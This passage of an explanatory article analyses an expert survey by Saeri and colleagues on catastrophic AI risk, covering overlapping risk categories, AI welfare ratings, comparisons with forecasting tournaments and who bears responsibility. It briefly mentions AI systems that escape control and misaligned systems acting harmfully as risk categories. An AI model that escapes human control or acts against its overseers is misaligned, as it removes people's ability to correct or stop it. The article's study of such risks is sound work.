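"Dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" have almost the same chance of catastrophe, but adding the two chances would count some disasters twice. Saeri and colleagues intend "weapons and cyberattacks" to cover harms that require a person to use AI as a weapon, and "dangerous capabilities" to cover harms that could come from misuse, misalignment or an accident. They accept that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly fits both.

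Some experts did not keep to this distinction. One justified a rating for dangerous capabilities by pointing to casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Soldiers use those drones as weapons, so under the study's rule the casualties belong in the other category.

The overlap also means that the survey cannot provide a probability for loss of control. The 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities covers their use by terrorists as well as AI systems that escape, and the figure for misalignment includes harmful behaviour by systems that people could still switch off.

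Saeri and colleagues write in their supplement that the repository's designers meant the 24 subdomains not to overlap, but Slattery and colleagues say that many risks span several domains. Overlap does little harm in a checklist, because an auditor who considers a biological weapon twice loses only a few minutes. It is more serious in a survey, where readers are likely to compare the results or add them up.

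### Why the experts could not rate AI welfare

The ten kinds of harm did not include harm to AI systems, so experts were told to use the human and civil rights column and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". Many found this difficult.

Their comments show that they were answering different questions. One was more than 99.999 per cent sure that there was no such risk, but thought that if there was one, people might cause far more suffering than all factory farming. Another mainly worried that people would make harmful decisions because they wrongly believed that AI systems could suffer. A third worried that people would treat AI systems as tools without considering whether they were sentient.

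Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn that its low ratings do not mean experts consider it unimportant. The scale has a similar gap for animals. To rate such harms, experts had to decide how the suffering of an AI system or an animal compares with human deaths, and the survey gave them no guidance on this.

### Belief and frequency

Saeri and colleagues describe the Delphi figures as summaries of expert belief, "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The figures do not come from counting past cases, as an insurer's figures for house fires do, so a rating of 21.5 per cent does not mean that about a fifth of similar five-year periods have ended in catastrophe.

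The figures will be hard to check even in 2030. If governments adopt strict rules before then, the business-as-usual scenario will never have happened. Even if there is no catastrophe, a 10 per cent estimate may have been right.

The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe will happen, and the individual figures do not give it. For 18 risks with a 10 per cent chance each, it would be about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, and 10 per cent if they always happened together. The real figure is probably somewhere between, because a race between developers could make several disasters more likely at once.

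MIT Sloan describes the risks as far above "standard tolerability thresholds", and Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many frameworks. The guidelines they cite come from two US agencies that manage dams. Engineers can inspect a dam and study the records of others that failed. A limit designed for estimates based on such evidence is less suited to opinions about events that have never happened, although a government may reasonably act on those opinions.

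### Forecasters and the meaning of "catastrophe"

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results appeared in 2023, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone is about 60 times the upper end of that range.

Much of the gap may come from the definition of "catastrophic", another word with several meanings:

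| Source | Minimum for a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm |
| Chin | Several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order |
| Forecasting tournament | 800 million deaths |

The tournament's forecasters and the Delphi panel may disagree about the scale of the danger much less than their percentages imply. The tournament's 0.35 per cent chance of 800 million deaths is an expected loss of 2.8 million lives, and its 0.01 per cent chance is an expected loss of 80,000. The Delphi panel's 21.5 per cent chance of one million deaths is an expected loss of 215,000, which lies between the two. The comparison is rough, because the thresholds are only minimums and some of the panel's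 catastrophes would kill no one.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do. They chose specialists because few general forecasters know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. That expertise is a good reason to trust the panel's descriptions of how harm could arise, but a weaker reason to trust its percentages.

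Saeri and colleagues add that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose test that estimates of 20 per cent and 2 per cent would pass. The forecasting question they cite also uses different thresholds (1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss).

### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk, and how responsible each group is for addressing it. They rated AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Of the 14 economic sectors they rated, they considered information, finance and national security the most exposed. National security is a sector in this survey rather than a category of risk, so the experts could rate its exposure to false information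 as well as to weapons.

Separating the groups also helps with cases like example B. One expert considered a bank "highly vulnerable" to AI bias, but considered a person who is denied a loan or a job because of it "extremely vulnerable". A rejected applicant never chose to use the hiring model and may not know it exists.

The experts disagreed more about responsibility. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that blaming the manufacturer for stabbings would only lead to blunt knives. Others replied that developers make the design choices that affect everyone downstream. Better evidence could settle some disputes about who is exposed, but Saeri and colleagues think disagreements about responsibility are largely about values.

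They also think developers have too little incentive to make models safer, because a developer that delays a model to do so bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to other people. They therefore recommend regulation, liability and mandatory insurance, which would make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause.
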